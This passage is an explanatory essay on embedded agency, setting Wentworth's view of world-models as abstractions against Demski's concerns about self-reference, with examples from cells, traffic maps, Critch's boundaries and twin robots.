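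On this view, a world-model that fits inside an agent is a summary of this kind. To make decisions, the agent needs a summary that shows which parts of the world its choices will change. To deal with subsystems or other agents, it has to recognise other things that make summaries.

Wentworth also expects the rules for models that include themselves to follow from a theory of ordinary models. Suppose a traffic map sends all 1,000 drivers to the emptier of two identical roads. That road fills up, so the map is wrong. If the map instead picks a road at random for each driver, each road will usually get between about 484 and 516 drivers, so a forecast of equal traffic will be roughly correct.

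Demski doubts that theorists can leave self-reference until later. He thinks that if they ignore it, they will adopt tempting simplifications that eventually fail, and that any theory of agents has to explain how agents learn and remain able to trust themselves over time. Wentworth replies that people understood a lot about what cats want long before anyone knew about evolution. He accepts that natural systems mostly lack planned self-modification, so a theory based on them would probably be incomplete. But he compares such a theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which physicists needed before they could develop general relativity.

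Sorting the problems by what they require partly supports both views. Wentworth is right that even a cell has the problem of modelling a large world with a small memory. But nothing about a cell would lead anyone to the five-and-ten problem or Löb's theorem, so a theory that covered every bacterium could still fail to address them.

Abstraction also may not be enough to recover beliefs. The counter that stores heads minus tails is an excellent summary in Wentworth's sense, because its next value depends only on its current value and the next flip. But the counter has more than one consistent reading, so a biologist who found the right summary would know which quantity in a cell to look at, but not what probability it stands for. The same behaviour may also have several good summaries. One critic noted that a person and their phone are about as predictable as the person alone. Wentworth, though,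 expects very few summaries to be natural.

Others, such as nostalgebraist, doubt that any ideal theory will carry over to embedded agents. If they are right, a more elegant replacement for AIXI that no machine can run would not explain why a particular cell or brain works.

On a more optimistic view, real boundaries preserve much of the Cartesian picture. Andrew Critch, who studies the theory of agents, defines a living system partly by a boundary that approximately separates its inside from its outside. Some features of the boundary carry influence inwards, like a screen, and others carry it outwards, like a controller. Such a boundary resembles a Markov blanket, but Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain it. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, fences and national borders.

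The experiments on *E. coli* support this view for cells. Mattingly and colleagues only had to choose an input and an output to measure how well the cell used its information, without first settling where the cell ends. A physical boundary is less useful for systems that reason about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same program and the same experiences, so they always make the same decisions. Their separate casings don't settle whether each robot should reason as if it controls one body or both.
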